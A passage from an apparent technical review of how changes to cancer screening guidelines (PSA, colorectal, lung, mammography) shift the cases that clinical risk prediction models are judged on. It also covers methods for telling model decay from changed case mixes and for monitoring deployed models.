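| Median predicted risk in Stockholm | 3.3% | 20% |
| AUC in Stockholm | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Biopsies avoided at a 4% threshold | 57% | Under 0.1% |
| Significant cancers missed at that threshold | 30% | Almost none |

The Rotterdam calculator ranked the men slightly better, probably because it uses prostate volume, but its probabilities were far too low. The observed odds of significant cancer were about three times the predicted odds. A clinic that followed the recommended 4% threshold would have missed almost a third of these cancers. Engel and colleagues weighed missed cancers against unnecessary biopsies and found that, at any threshold below 13%, using the calculator was worse than biopsying every man. The PBCG calculator's probabilities were more accurate, though somewhat too high at the lower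 end.

In Stockholm, the calculator from a screening trial failed, while the one from referral clinics did fairly well. The testing regimes alone would suggest the opposite, because Stockholm was also a screening study. But the two screening studies differed greatly. In the Dutch trial 23% of participants had a biopsy, compared with 11% in Stockholm, so the Dutch doctors may have biopsied more men at low risk. Repeated testing would also have removed many cancers from the Dutch group over time.

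With the same 4% threshold, the two calculators gave the same biopsy recommendation for only 36% of the men. After the researchers adjusted both calculators to the Swedish data, this rose to 92%, which suggests that most of the differences came from the overall level of risk they predicted.

### Calibration in Chicago

*A comparative effectiveness analysis of the PBCG vs. PCPT risks calculators* (Carbunaru, Nettey and colleagues, 2019) compared the two calculators in a more mixed population: 954 men who had a first biopsy at five Chicago hospitals between 2009 and 2014. About a third of them had significant cancer.

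| Group | Men | Significant cancer found | Median PCPT prediction | Median PBCG prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 463 | 37.8% | 25% | 45% |
| White | 355 | 33.8% | 7% | 26% |
| Other | 136 | 19.1% | 11.5% | 37.5% |

A median prediction is only a rough guide to calibration, because a few men with very high scores can raise the average, but the researchers' calibration curves show a similar pattern. The PCPT calculator underestimated risk in White men, for whom the PBCG version did better. In the other two groups, the PBCG calculator overestimated risk, and the PCPT version seemed better calibrated. The groups were fairly small, and statistical tests found no significant difference in calibration between the calculators. The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.64 for PCPT and 0.65 for PBCG.

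At a 10% threshold, the PCPT calculator would have spared 336 men a biopsy and missed 80 of the 321 significant cancers. The PBCG calculator would have spared 28 men a biopsy and missed 4 of the cancers.

The results for White men fit the idea that the testing regime matters. Men who have a biopsy because a trial offers it are likely to be at lower risk than men with the same PSA whom a doctor has referred, so a calculator built on trial data should underestimate risk in a clinic. But a difference in regime should push the errors for all three groups in the same direction, so it does not explain why the PBCG calculator overestimated risk in Black men and not in White men. The make-up of the original data may be part of the reason, since only 3.3% of the men in the PCPT calculator's data and 13% of those in the PBCG calculator's data were Black.

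Recruitment in Chicago began before the 2012 recommendation and ended after it. Carbunaru and colleagues analyzed all the years together, so their results don't show whether either calculator became less accurate when screening declined.

### Biopsy technique, grading, MRI and family history

Several things besides screening could have produced these errors, most obviously the number of cores taken per biopsy. Dutch doctors took six, while doctors in Stockholm took ten to twelve. More cores find more cancers, so a calculator built on six-core biopsies would underestimate the risk of finding cancer in Stockholm even if both groups of men had the same disease.

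Dutch pathologists scored the trial's biopsies before an international revision of grading in 2005, and they may have given a Gleason score of 6 to some tumours that would now score 7. This would also make the Rotterdam predictions too low. A difference in how significant cancer is defined cannot explain the low predictions, because the Rotterdam calculator also counts some larger tumours with a low Gleason score as significant, which should have made its predictions higher.

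More recently, many doctors have started to order a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan first and skip the biopsy if the scan looks clear, so the men who still have a biopsy are at higher risk than their PSA alone would indicate. Davik, Remmers and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing prostate biopsies and magnetic resonance imaging with prostate cancer risk stratification*, tested the Rotterdam calculator on 303 Norwegian men who had both a scan and a biopsy in 2016 and 2017. Significant cancer was present in 41%, and the observed odds were about four times the predicted odds. A newer version of the calculator that includes the MRI result was almost perfectly calibrated. The newer version also comes from more recent patients, so this does not prove that MRI caused the older version's error.

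MRI cannot explain the changes in Brooklyn, because the hospital did not use it for diagnosis, and every man there had a twelve-core biopsy. The rise in PSA and in the share of positive cores is therefore easier to link to screening. Tam and colleagues still could not tell whether family doctors were testing different men or urologists were waiting for a higher PSA before a biopsy.

Calculators that use family history can give wrong estimates when clinics record it differently. In Stockholm, 14% of the men had a father, brother or son with prostate cancer, compared with 18% in the PBCG data and 25% of White men in Chicago, where patients filled in a questionnaire. Some of that variation may come from how carefully clinics asked. If a clinic enters "no" for every man whose history is unknown, a calculator that uses family history will underestimate the risk for some of them. The Rotterdam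 calculator does not use family history, so poor records of it cannot have caused the calculator's error in Sweden. The 2026 guideline will make detailed records more important, because how often a man should be tested will depend on whether his relative was diagnosed before 65, which a plain "yes" does not show.

None of these studies isolates the effect of screening. Engel and colleagues attribute the low Dutch detection rate partly to the larger share of men who had a biopsy and partly to the six-core technique, but they could not say how much each contributed. It will be similarly hard to separate the effects of different changes after November 2026. According to a summary by the Institut national du cancer (2026), a recent amendment to an early-detection guideline revises the evidence ratings for MRI before a first biopsy and for biopsy technique. If doctors change those practices while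 PSA testing increases, a simple comparison of earlier and later records will mix the effects of all these changes.

### Lung cancer: younger people and lighter smokers

Eligibility for lung cancer screening depends on age and on smoking history in pack-years, the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by the number of years. In 2021 the USPSTF lowered the starting age for yearly low-dose CT scans from 55 to 50 and the minimum smoking history from 30 pack-years to 20. People who had quit smoking more than 15 years earlier remained ineligible.

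PracticeUpdate's *Eligibility for Lung Cancer Screening Up With 2021 USPSTF Recommendations* reports that 2,063,840 of the newly eligible people were aged 50 to 54 and 4,020,879 had 20 to 29 pack-years. These figures cannot be added because some people belong to both groups. For example, a 52-year-old with 25 pack-years met neither the old age criterion nor the old smoking criterion but meets both new ones. The smoking change brought in about twice as many people as the age change, and they can be of any eligible age, so checking an older model only at ages 50 to 54 would miss most of those affected.

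As with colorectal cancer, scans will find some tumours that cause no symptoms, and a model trained on earlier records should predict too few diagnoses among the newly screened. But lighter smokers have a lower risk than the people already eligible, so the average risk among those screened can fall even as the number of recorded cancers rises. The size of the older model's error will depend on how many newly eligible people have a scan.

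*Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models*, by Feng, Guida and colleagues, is the largest recent comparison of lung models. It tested 16 models on 641,830 Americans aged 50 to 80 who had smoked, using data from 12 cohorts. It compared racial and ethnic groups, but did not compare similar people before and after 2021, so its results cannot show whether the models became less accurate over time.

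The differences between groups were large. For Black participants, 11 of the 16 models predicted fewer than three cancers for every four that occurred. Fifteen models ranked Black participants by risk less accurately than White participants, and 13 were least accurate for Asian participants, of whom there were only 6,390. The researchers then set each model's threshold to select 38.0% of participants, the same share as the 2021 criteria. All the models selected people more efficiently on average than the criteria. The best, PLCOm2012, selected about 37 people for each lung cancer. No strategy was best on every measure while also reducing the differences between groups.

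These results matter because a new guideline can change the mix of people a model is used on. Suppose O/E is 1.4 for Black patients and 1.0 for everyone else. If Black patients account for 10% of the expected cases, the overall ratio is 1.04. If wider criteria raise that share to 15%, the ratio rises to 1.06, even though the model's accuracy has not changed for either group.

Sybil, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Massachusetts General Hospital, estimates the risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single low-dose CT scan. Its developers trained it on the National Lung Screening Trial, which enrolled people aged 55 to 74 with at least 30 pack-years and so included none of the newly eligible people. Published tests of Sybil do not seem to report results separately for people aged 50 to 54 or for those with 20 to 29 pack-years, so its accuracy in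 these groups remains uncertain.

There is some reason to expect Sybil to work for lighter smokers, because a suspicious spot on a scan probably looks much the same after 25 pack-years as after 35. Everyone Sybil scores has had a scan, so it avoids the problem of tumours going undetected in unscreened people. If Sybil errs, it may well err in the opposite direction from a model that reads records, because a model trained on heavy smokers could overestimate the risk of a lighter smoker whose lungs look similar.

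### Breast cancer: mammograms from 40

In 2024 the USPSTF recommended a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74. Its earlier recommendation started at 50 and left women in their forties to decide for themselves. The change lowers the starting age by ten years, twice as much as for colorectal cancer, but its effect on the records is likely to be smaller. Many women in their forties already had mammograms, according to the 2006 survey described earlier, so an older model's training data would include many screen-detected cancers from this age group. The model should still predict too few diagnoses if the new advice leads women who had been waiting until 50 to start earlier.

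Mirai, a model developed at MIT, uses a woman's mammogram to estimate her risk of breast cancer over the next five years. A British evaluation covered 134,217 screening examinations and 524 interval cancers, about four per 1,000 examinations. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one, which in Britain is three years later. Since all the women had just been screened, few of those labelled healthy can have had a large tumour that nobody had looked for.

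Even so, these data can only partly show whether models that read scans are less affected by a change in starting age. Routine British invitations begin at 50, so we can learn little about women of 40 to 45 by comparing age groups. Younger women also tend to have denser breast tissue, which can hide tumours on a mammogram. The type of cancer also differs, because most interval cancers are found through symptoms, whereas a lower starting age mainly adds cancers found by mammogram. If the 524 cases were split into four equal age groups of 131, each AUC would have a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, so moderate differences between ages could go unnoticed.

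What a model predicts may matter more than whether it uses scans or records. If a model detects tumours already visible on today's image, its labels depend little on the guideline. Mirai and Sybil predict later diagnoses, which depend on who returns for another scan and how soon. Suppose two women have identical mammograms and the same slow-growing tumour, too small to see. Mirai would give both the same score. But if one has another mammogram in two years and the other stops being screened, the first may have a cancer recorded within five years and the second may not. These models are therefore protected from errors caused by tumours hidden at the outset, but not from those caused by changes in later testing.

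### The expected direction of error

Nobody seems to have tested the same model on comparable people before and after most of these changes. The directions of effect given below are mainly inferred from how the labels change, with some support from the Montreal and Brooklyn biopsies for the 2012 change.

| Change | Effect on the cases found | Expected error of a model trained before it |
|---|---|---|
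| 2012, USPSTF advises against PSA screening | Fewer cases, mainly low-grade ones | Too many diagnoses predicted in the population, but possibly too few high-grade cancers among men who have a biopsy |
| 2018, USPSTF leaves the PSA test to individual choice at 55 to 69 | Probably somewhat more cases, in a rise that began in 2014 | Slightly too few diagnoses predicted, if the training data come from the years of low testing |
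| 2026, ACS recommends regular PSA tests | More cases if doctors follow it, especially among Black men and men with a family history | Too few diagnoses predicted, most of all in the groups tested every year |
| 2021, USPSTF widens lung screening | More early tumours in younger people and lighter smokers | Too few diagnoses predicted from records, but perhaps too many from scans |
| 2024, USPSTF recommends mammograms from 40 | Some additional cases at 40 to 49 | Too few diagnoses predicted, probably by a small margin |

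## Telling a worse model from a changed set of cases

The simplest way to check a prediction model is to compare this year's score with last year's. The score depends on the cases as well as the model, so a drop in AUC from 0.80 to 0.75 does not necessarily mean that the model is out of date. In the invented cohort, measured sensitivity fell from 67% to 41% although the model flagged the same people, because screening had added cases that were harder to predict.

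A change in the cases can also make a model look better. If clinics postpone routine screening for a year, most of the cancers they record will be in people with symptoms such as bleeding, whom a model tends to rank highly, so its AUC will rise. A score based on few cases is also unreliable. If there are 20 cases a year, a model that flags half of all cases in the long run will flag 7 or fewer (a sensitivity of 35% or lower) in about one year in eight.

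### Two models tested on the same data

Ji and colleagues get around this by training a second model on current data and testing both models on current data. The newer model is a yardstick for how well the same method could have predicted this year's cases. By their definition, an outcome has shifted between year t − 1 and year t if

φ(model from t, data from t) − φ(model from t − 1, data from t) > 0

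Here φ is any measure on which higher is better. Ji and colleagues used AUC.

The year-on-year comparison tests one model on two sets of data instead. Write A for the old model's AUC last year, B for its AUC this year, and C for the new model's AUC this year. Then

A − B = (C − B) + (A − C)

The left side is the drop a hospital would notice. C − B is the part a newer model could recover, and A − C is the change in how predictable the outcome is. For new headache diagnoses, for example, the 2019 model had an AUC of 0.638 in 2019 and 0.616 in 2020. The 2020 model reached 0.634 in 2020. Of the total drop of 0.022, about 0.018 came from using an outdated model and 0.004 from the diagnoses becoming slightly harder to predict.

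Ji and colleagues fitted models instead of comparing the two years' data directly because, with more than 15,000 features, too few patients share any given combination to estimate P(Y|X). Also, a difference between two datasets matters to a clinic only if it affects predictions.

### From two models to a list of shifted outcomes

The algorithm first divides the patients into training, validation and test groups, and keeps all of a patient's records in the same group. It then works as follows:

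1. Fit one logistic regression to last year's records and another to this year's.
2. Give each of this year's records a label z, which is 1 if the old model has the larger error. For logistic regression, this means that the new model's prediction was closer to what actually happened.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts z from the patient's features and outcome. The result is a rule that describes a subgroup, such as people aged 45 to 50 who receive a cancer diagnosis. A test of the whole population skips steps 2 and 3.
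4. Drop the task unless at least 25 patients had the outcome in each year, both models do better than chance, and the new model is already significantly ahead on the validation data.
5. Measure the difference in AUC on the test group, and estimate how often chance alone would produce one as large.
6. Correct for the number of tests, and keep only differences in AUC above 0.01.

Step 5 uses a permutation test. If the two models were equally good, it would not matter which had made which prediction. The computer therefore swaps their predictions for a random selection of patients, repeats this 2,000 times, and counts how often the resulting difference is larger than the observed difference. It swaps all of a patient's predictions together because the average patient contributed 34 monthly records, and treating these as separate people would make the result look more certain than it is.

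The correction in step 6 is needed because 1,000 tests of outcomes that had not changed would produce about 50 false alarms at the usual 5% threshold. Ji and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold so that false alarms should make up no more than 5% of the flagged tasks.

### What the scan of insurance claims found

The researchers applied the algorithm to claims from a private insurer, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, covering over 1.6 million people from 2015 to 2020. The 242 outcomes were 100 first-time diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. Each task compares one outcome in one year with the year before. There were five comparisons for each laboratory result and procedure group but three for each diagnosis, because the researchers needed a longer history to confirm that a diagnosis was new. That makes 1,010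 tasks (142 × 5 + 100 × 3).

In the whole population, 98 tasks (9.7%) had shifted. Of these, 62 were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted care. About a quarter of that year's tasks shifted, compared with fewer than 5% in earlier years. The 2020 shifts included colonoscopy, colon polyps, breast cancer screening and cervical screening, while nearly all the earlier shifts concerned laboratory results. In 93.0% of all tasks, the algorithm found at least one subgroup with a shift.

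The year-on-year comparison flagged 72 tasks in the whole population, but only 37 of them were among the 98. It therefore missed 61 shifts and flagged 35 tasks where the two-model test did not support a shift.

One of the missed shifts, in 2020, was in predicting who would have a colonoscopy in the next three months. The 2019 model had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019, so comparing the two years showed no problem, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still. The old model's shortcomings were hidden because colonoscopies had become easier to predict, perhaps because hospitals postponed routine ones and went ahead with those that had a clear medical reason.

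Ji and colleagues classify this case as label shift because the share of people who had a colonoscopy fell. But a lower share alone can hardly explain the gap between the models, because strict label shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which leaves the AUC unchanged. The kinds of patients who had a colonoscopy probably changed as well.

One of the false alarms concerned high prothrombin time, a test result that may mean blood is clotting slowly. The 2017 model's AUC fell from 2017 to 2018, but the 2018 model did about as well as the 2017 model on the 2018 data, so replacing the old model would have gained almost nothing. The same thing happened between 2019 and 2020. Random fluctuation could explain both drops.

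Recorded outcomes can change even when patients' health has not. Between 2017 and 2018, laboratories switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function and recorded the result under a different code. The old model could correctly predict that a patient's kidneys were working poorly and still be marked wrong, because the low value now appeared under the new code. After the researchers merged the six kidney outcomes into one, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91. Merging codes cannot recover undetected cancers, because they do not appear in the records under any code.

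The closest parallel to a screening guideline is a change in payment rules. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, stopped paying for inpatient consultations in 2018. The share of Medicare patients who had a consultation fell from 1.3% in 2018 to 0.4% in 2019, while the share of other patients stayed at 0.4%. The model had no feature for type of insurance, but heart failure is much more common among Medicare patients, so it became a much weaker predictor. On the 2019 data, the 2018 model had an AUC of 0.741 and the 2019 model had an AUC of 0.760.

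### What the study could not detect

The last year tested was 2020, so the results cannot show the effect of the USPSTF's 2021 change to colorectal screening, but they do cover the ACS's change in May 2018. The colonoscopy outcome did not shift in 2018 or 2019, which fits the survey finding that uptake at ages 45 to 49 had not risen by 2021. But people in their late forties are a small part of the insured population, so a moderate change among them could have gone unnoticed.

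Because Ji and colleagues used AUC, their test also cannot detect predictions that are uniformly too low. A lower screening age mainly makes predictions too low, so a developer should probably also run the test with a measure of calibration.

The method works only in retrospect, because someone has to collect enough current data to train a new model and then wait for the outcomes. That wait was three months in this study and would be two years for a model that predicts cancer over two years. The year-on-year comparison needs no new model, so it may show a change sooner.

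### Subgroups chosen for their errors

The 93.0% figure needs careful reading because the rule that defines a subgroup can use the outcome as well as the features. Using the outcome helps to describe newly detected cancers, but it also makes it easy to find a subgroup in which the newer model performs better.

Suppose two models are equally good overall, but by chance the newer one gives slightly higher scores to women and the older one to men. The newer model will have the higher AUC in a subgroup of women with the disease and men without it, and the older model will have the higher AUC if the sexes are reversed. Testing on held-out patients does not remove these differences, because the models will also score those patients differently by sex.

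Ji and colleagues checked one outcome and found that models from different years differed more than two models trained on different portions of the same year's data, so at least for that outcome, the differences were more than chance. Even so, the 93.0% probably means that models from different years nearly always disagree somewhere, not that nearly every outdated model harms an identifiable group of patients.

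*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter search called SHIFT, which defines subgroups by features alone. Before the search begins, the user sets the minimum subgroup size and the smallest drop in performance that matters. SHIFT then uses one part of the data to find a subgroup and the rest to test it. In one simulation where outcomes changed only for a small group, SHIFT detected the change in 56% of runs, compared with 26% and 6% for two older tests.

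The researchers also applied SHIFT to a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving mainly disadvantaged patients, and by 15.4 points in one subgroup. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, which had been extracted differently at the two hospitals. After the researchers corrected this, the changed mix of patients no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

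SHIFT would need some adaptation for cancer screening. The experiments measured the share of wrong predictions, which hardly changes for a rare disease. For example, the 19 additional cancers in the invented cohort would lower accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points. SHIFT also compares a single model across two datasets, so it cannot show whether a newer model would have done better.

### Test sets that mix the years

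The newer model in the two-model test serves only as a comparison. Nobody could have used it during the year in question, because its training data came from that same year. Many published models report performance from a similar arrangement, in which developers pool all the years and set aside a random portion of patients for testing. If the pooled years run from 2017 to 2024, the training data already include cancers that screening found in 47-year-olds after 2021, so the test does not measure how well a model from 2020 would have predicted them.

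Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022), in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, introduced EMDOT, a framework for measuring how much pooling data across years overstates a model's performance. For each year, EMDOT trains a model only on data available by then and tests it on every later year. The expanded version, *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023), covers six data sources, including US registry records of breast, colon and lung cancer diagnosed from 1975 to 2013. In most years, the model trained on pooled data scored higher than any model developers could have had at the time. None of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health had tested a model over time.

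The best choice of method can also depend on how the models are tested. With pooled data, a neural network had the highest AUC for colon and lung cancer and tied for the highest for breast cancer. Logistic regression overtook it once the models were about 5 years old for colon cancer, 4 for lung and 30 for breast. Several registry models lost much of their accuracy around 2003, when codes describing how far a tumour had spread disappeared from the data. These models predicted five-year survival after a diagnosis, so the results are only weak evidence about screening. Performance was fairly stable in the intensive care, liver transplant and chest X-ray data.

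How much a random split overstates a model's performance also depends on the period. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of ad clicks, found that the AUC from a random split was about 0.014 too high in one period and almost exactly right in another.

Splitting patients by date is not always possible, because public medical datasets often disguise dates to protect privacy. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) had to reconstruct the approximate order of hospital admissions to separate earlier patients from later ones. A split by date also does not show why performance changed. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) notes that its chronological test mainly measures robustness to a large change in the mix of patients, rather than to the passage of time.

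### A newer model can win by predicting who gets screened

Another problem with using a newer model as the yardstick is that its score also depends on recorded diagnoses, which after a guideline change depend partly on who goes for screening.

Suppose 100,000 people aged 45 to 49 have health insurance and another 100,000 do not. In each group, 100 people have colorectal cancer, and symptoms lead to a diagnosis for 30 of them within the year. After the starting age for screening falls, 40% of the insured are screened and none of the uninsured are. If the test finds 90% of tumours, doctors record about 55 cancers among the insured and still 30 among the uninsured.

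An old model that ignores insurance gives everyone the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. A new model that scores insured people higher has an AUC of 0.57 on the recorded diagnoses, a clear shift under the definition of Ji and colleagues. But insured and uninsured people have the same amount of cancer, so both models have an AUC of 0.5 when measured against the actual disease. The new model could do harm, because a clinic that used it to decide whom to test next would favour the insured, who have about 45 undetected cancers left, over the uninsured, who have 70.

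The two-model test shows that the old model no longer predicts recorded diagnoses as well as it could, which a hospital needs to know to plan for the number of patients it will treat. The test does not show which model is better at finding people with cancer.

Real records contain many clues about who gets medical attention. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites an analysis of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and care-team activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, did almost as well as published models that used full records.

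Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they study the causes of cancer. Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023), in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*, use the term surveillance bias for differences in observed disease frequency that come from detection rather than risk. In the simulations in *A mathematical model of case-ascertainment bias*, unequal use of chest X-rays by smokers and non-smokers was enough to distort the estimated effect of smoking on lung cancer.

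### Correcting for who was tested

One remedy is to estimate how well each model would have done if everyone's disease status were known. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to do this when a model moves to a new population and the old population has results only for tested people. Each tested person's prediction error gets the weight

[p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × [1 / P(tested | x)]

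The first factor corrects for the changed mix of patients and the second for unequal testing. The full method also predicts the error for each kind of patient, so that a mistake in the weights affects the result less.

Ulichney and Coston tried their method on intensive care records with simulated outcomes, so they knew the right answer. It was less biased than three alternatives at the hospitals whose patients differed from the original ones. But when they added an unrecorded factor that affected both testing and disease, as family history can, every method became biased. Like Chang and Wiens's method, theirs requires that every kind of person has some chance of being tested.

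The alternative is to change which cases count, by sorting them according to how doctors found them or by choosing an outcome that depends less on screening.

### Separate results by how the cancer was found

A model's overall score can conceal large differences in how well it predicts different kinds of cases. In *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening*, Tendero, Larroza and colleagues (2025) tested their model, which uses personal data and a mammogram that radiologists judged clear to predict breast cancer over the next two years. The test included 418 women who developed cancer and 1,775 who did not, all from a Spanish screening programme. The AUC was 0.75 overall, but 0.79 for the 320 screen-detected cancers and 0.59 for the 98 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screens.

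The mix of cases could therefore change this model's score a lot. If the numbers were reversed, with 98 screen-detected cancers and 320 interval cancers, the overall AUC would be about 0.64, although the model would be no worse at predicting either kind. This model is better at predicting screen-detected cancers, whereas ColonFlag seems to find fewer cancers in people without symptoms. More screening could therefore make a model based on mammograms look better and one based on blood counts look worse.

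For colorectal cancer, a hospital could track the old model's sensitivity for symptom-detected cases alone. If it stays stable while overall sensitivity falls, the fall is probably due to new cases added by screening rather than a deterioration in the model. The comparison is inexact because screening also catches some slow-growing tumours before they cause symptoms, so the remaining symptom-detected cases may differ from earlier ones.

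The main difficulty is collecting information on how each cancer was found. In *Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany*, this information was missing for 12,827 of 32,169 women (40%). Leaving these women out could bias the results if, for instance, clinics document screening more carefully than other routes to diagnosis. Splitting the cases by how they were found also leaves fewer in each group, which makes the estimates less precise.

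Screen-detected cases can also include people with symptoms. *Risk Models to Predict Screen-Detected and Interval Breast Cancers* used more than a million Australian mammograms and found that women who reported symptoms when they came for screening had seven times the risk of a screen-detected cancer and 23 times the risk of an advanced screen-detected cancer. A model that does well on screen-detected cases may do so partly because it identifies people who already had symptoms.

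The Australian results also show that a feature can predict one kind of case more strongly than another. Women aged 70 and over had about four times the risk of a screen-detected cancer but only a 40% higher risk of an interval cancer. Women with dense breasts had a 40% higher risk of a screen-detected cancer and twice the risk of an interval cancer. A model trained after screening expands may therefore weight age and breast density differently, even if their effects on the disease have not changed.

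### Advanced cancers and cancers between screens

A new guideline has less effect on which advanced cancers are diagnosed, at least at first, because these cancers usually cause symptoms and doctors would have found most of them anyway. If the old model still ranks advanced cases as well as before, the extra early cases probably explain most of the fall in its score. But there are fewer advanced cases, and insurance claims often do not give the stage, so researchers may have to link the claims to a cancer registry. After several years, successful screening will also reduce the number of advanced cancers and change who gets them. A model that predicts advanced cancer well may also be no help in finding tumours early.

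Everyone who could have an interval cancer has recently been screened, so a model's results on these cancers depend less on who chose to take a test. Screening also failed to catch these cancers, so a model that predicts them could help decide who needs another examination sooner.

Interval cancers are hard to predict, though. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* tested two mammogram programs, one that looks for existing tumours and one that estimates future risk. Each was set to leave 90% of healthy examinations unflagged. Both programs flagged 93.1% of the screen-detected cancers, but only 38.7% of the 217 interval cancers, and both missed 47.9% of them.

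Interval cancers tend to grow fast, and an evaluation limited to them leaves out everyone who has never been screened. In colorectal screening, the screening interval is one year for FIT but ten for colonoscopy, so results from people screened by the two methods are not directly comparable.

### Longer follow-up and deaths

A longer prediction window gives hidden tumours time to cause symptoms. If two people have the same tumour and only one is screened, a one-year window may include only the screened person's diagnosis, while a five-year window will probably include both. This reduces the advantage of a model that has only learned who gets screened.

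A longer follow-up window means waiting longer for results. For people who became eligible when the USPSTF lowered the starting age in May 2021, a five-year window closed only in May 2026. Some people change insurers or move away during that time, and predictions are less accurate further ahead. A longer window also includes tumours that started after the prediction date, some of which only screening will find. Colonoscopy can also lower the number of cancers, because removing polyps may prevent a cancer that the model correctly predicted. Overdiagnosed cancers remain a problem however long the window is.

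Counting deaths from cancer instead of diagnoses avoids the problem of overdiagnosis. But these deaths are rare among people in their late forties, may come many years after the diagnosis, and depend on treatment. Counting deaths also gives screen-detected cases much less weight. In the German data, 39% of women whose breast cancer was found through symptoms died during follow-up, compared with 9% of those whose cancer was found by screening mammography. The screen-detected group made up 80% of the cases in the two groups combined, but only 49% of the deaths.

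Part of that difference reflects earlier diagnosis and the kinds of tumour screening finds. *Screen-detected vs symptomatic breast cancer*, from 2008, estimated that age and a standard prognostic index accounted for 72% of the survival advantage of screen-detected patients.

Successful treatment can also make a model look less accurate than it is. If a model flags a 47-year-old, a doctor finds the cancer early and treatment saves the patient, an evaluation based on deaths will count the model's correct warning as a false alarm.

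## Monitoring a deployed model through a guideline change

After the screening age changes, the earliest signs of whether a prediction model still works come from outside the model. A hospital already using the model has to act on those signs because it cannot wait years to find out.

| What to watch | When a hospital knows it | Effect of a lower starting age |
|---|---|---|
| Published guidelines | Often months ahead, from a draft | Gives the new age band but not the uptake |
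| Test orders by age | Within days | Sharp rise in the new band |
| The model's inputs and scores | The same day | Little change at first |
| New diagnoses | Weeks to months after the tests | Rise in the new band |
| Outcomes over the full prediction window | After months or years | Full size of the model's error |

Hospitals often have some warning of a guideline change. The USPSTF published its draft advice against the PSA test seven months before the final version, and the ACS issued its colorectal recommendation three years before the USPSTF issued its own. Clinicians can still change their practice before the guideline changes, as they did at the New York hospital where PSA tests began to fall in 2010.

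Test orders are probably the most useful early signal. A hospital can count the stool tests and colonoscopies its doctors order each month for people aged 45 to 49. In the US hospital data described earlier, monthly screenings in this age group rose by 955%, while diagnoses recorded in the registries rose by about 40% over three years.

A hospital can also use the count to forecast diagnoses. In the invented cohort, a hospital that knew how many people had gone for a first screening could have predicted the 19 additional diagnoses before the first one was made. The forecast depends on a guess about how many cancers are undetected, and orders are an imperfect count of tests. Some patients never return the kit, an insurer may mail kits that the hospital doesn't know about, and a colonoscopy order is ambiguous unless it includes the reason.

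Diagnoses take longer because a patient with a positive stool test needs a colonoscopy, and a pathologist then has to examine the tissue. A hospital can read its own pathology reports within weeks, but the national registry analysis that covered 2022 did not appear until August 2025. Outcomes over the whole prediction window take even longer. *Validation is not enough* points out that hospitals do not have to wait for every outcome, because they can plan periodic checks that use incomplete labels, delayed outcomes or substitute events.

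### When the patients look the same

Many monitoring systems watch a model's inputs and scores because these are available immediately. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that this indirect monitoring may miss changes that matter to patients. A lower screening age is a clear example of such a change.

Suppose a clinic's 47-year-olds in 2022 have the same blood counts, past diagnoses and mix of men and women as those in 2017. A statistical test of the model's inputs and scores will not detect a change, even though the 2022 group is more likely to be screened. The inputs will eventually change as screening tests and removed polyps enter the records, but by then many of the cancers from the first round of screening will have been diagnosed.

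A model at the US Veterans Health Administration drifted in the opposite direction and came to overestimate risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied the Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates a veteran's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. They had 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million people from 2016 to 2021. In December 2018, the average predicted risk was 3.9%, and 3.9% of the veterans had the outcome. In December 2019, the average prediction was still 3.9%, but only 3.1% had the outcome, so the ratio of observed to expected cases had fallen from 1.0 to 0.8.

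The veterans' average age was 62.1 in every year of the study, but nineteen other inputs shifted substantially over the whole period, mostly between the end of 2019 and the end of 2020. These included office visits, telephone consultations and several laboratory values. When Kolla and colleagues refitted the model without the inputs they suspected of causing its decline in performance, the decline was no smaller. A hospital that finds a changed input has therefore not necessarily found the cause of the model's errors.

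Some methods try to estimate calibration without waiting for outcomes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical models, describes one that uses a regression model to estimate calibration from summaries of new patients' data, such as their average risk score. This method would probably miss a change in screening age, since those summaries would change little.

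Signals from the clinic's workflow, such as counts of test orders, may be more informative than changes in the patient population. *Validation is not enough* found that workflow signals tracked declining performance more consistently.

### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

Staff can sometimes notice a failing model without statistics. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses at the University of Michigan Hospital reported so many sepsis alerts during the first wave of the pandemic that the workload felt untenable. Total alerts rose at the hospitals studied even though they had fewer patients than usual. Michigan switched off its sepsis model in April 2020, and the committee in charge of its clinical AI had the authority to do this.

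Lowering the screening age does not cause a similar increase in alerts. In the invented cohort, the colorectal model keeps flagging the same 1,000 people, and the 19 additional patients have low scores that clinicians may never see. A gastroenterologist may well notice more cancers in people in their late forties, but has little reason to look up what a model predicted for them.

Counting alerts would not have helped with the veterans' model either. A common use of the score was to flag the top tenth of patients as high risk, so the share flagged was 10% every year. But the mix of patients in that tenth changed. In the first year of the study, 18.3% of the flagged veterans went into hospital or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% in the last year. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this drift added about 18,000 false positives.

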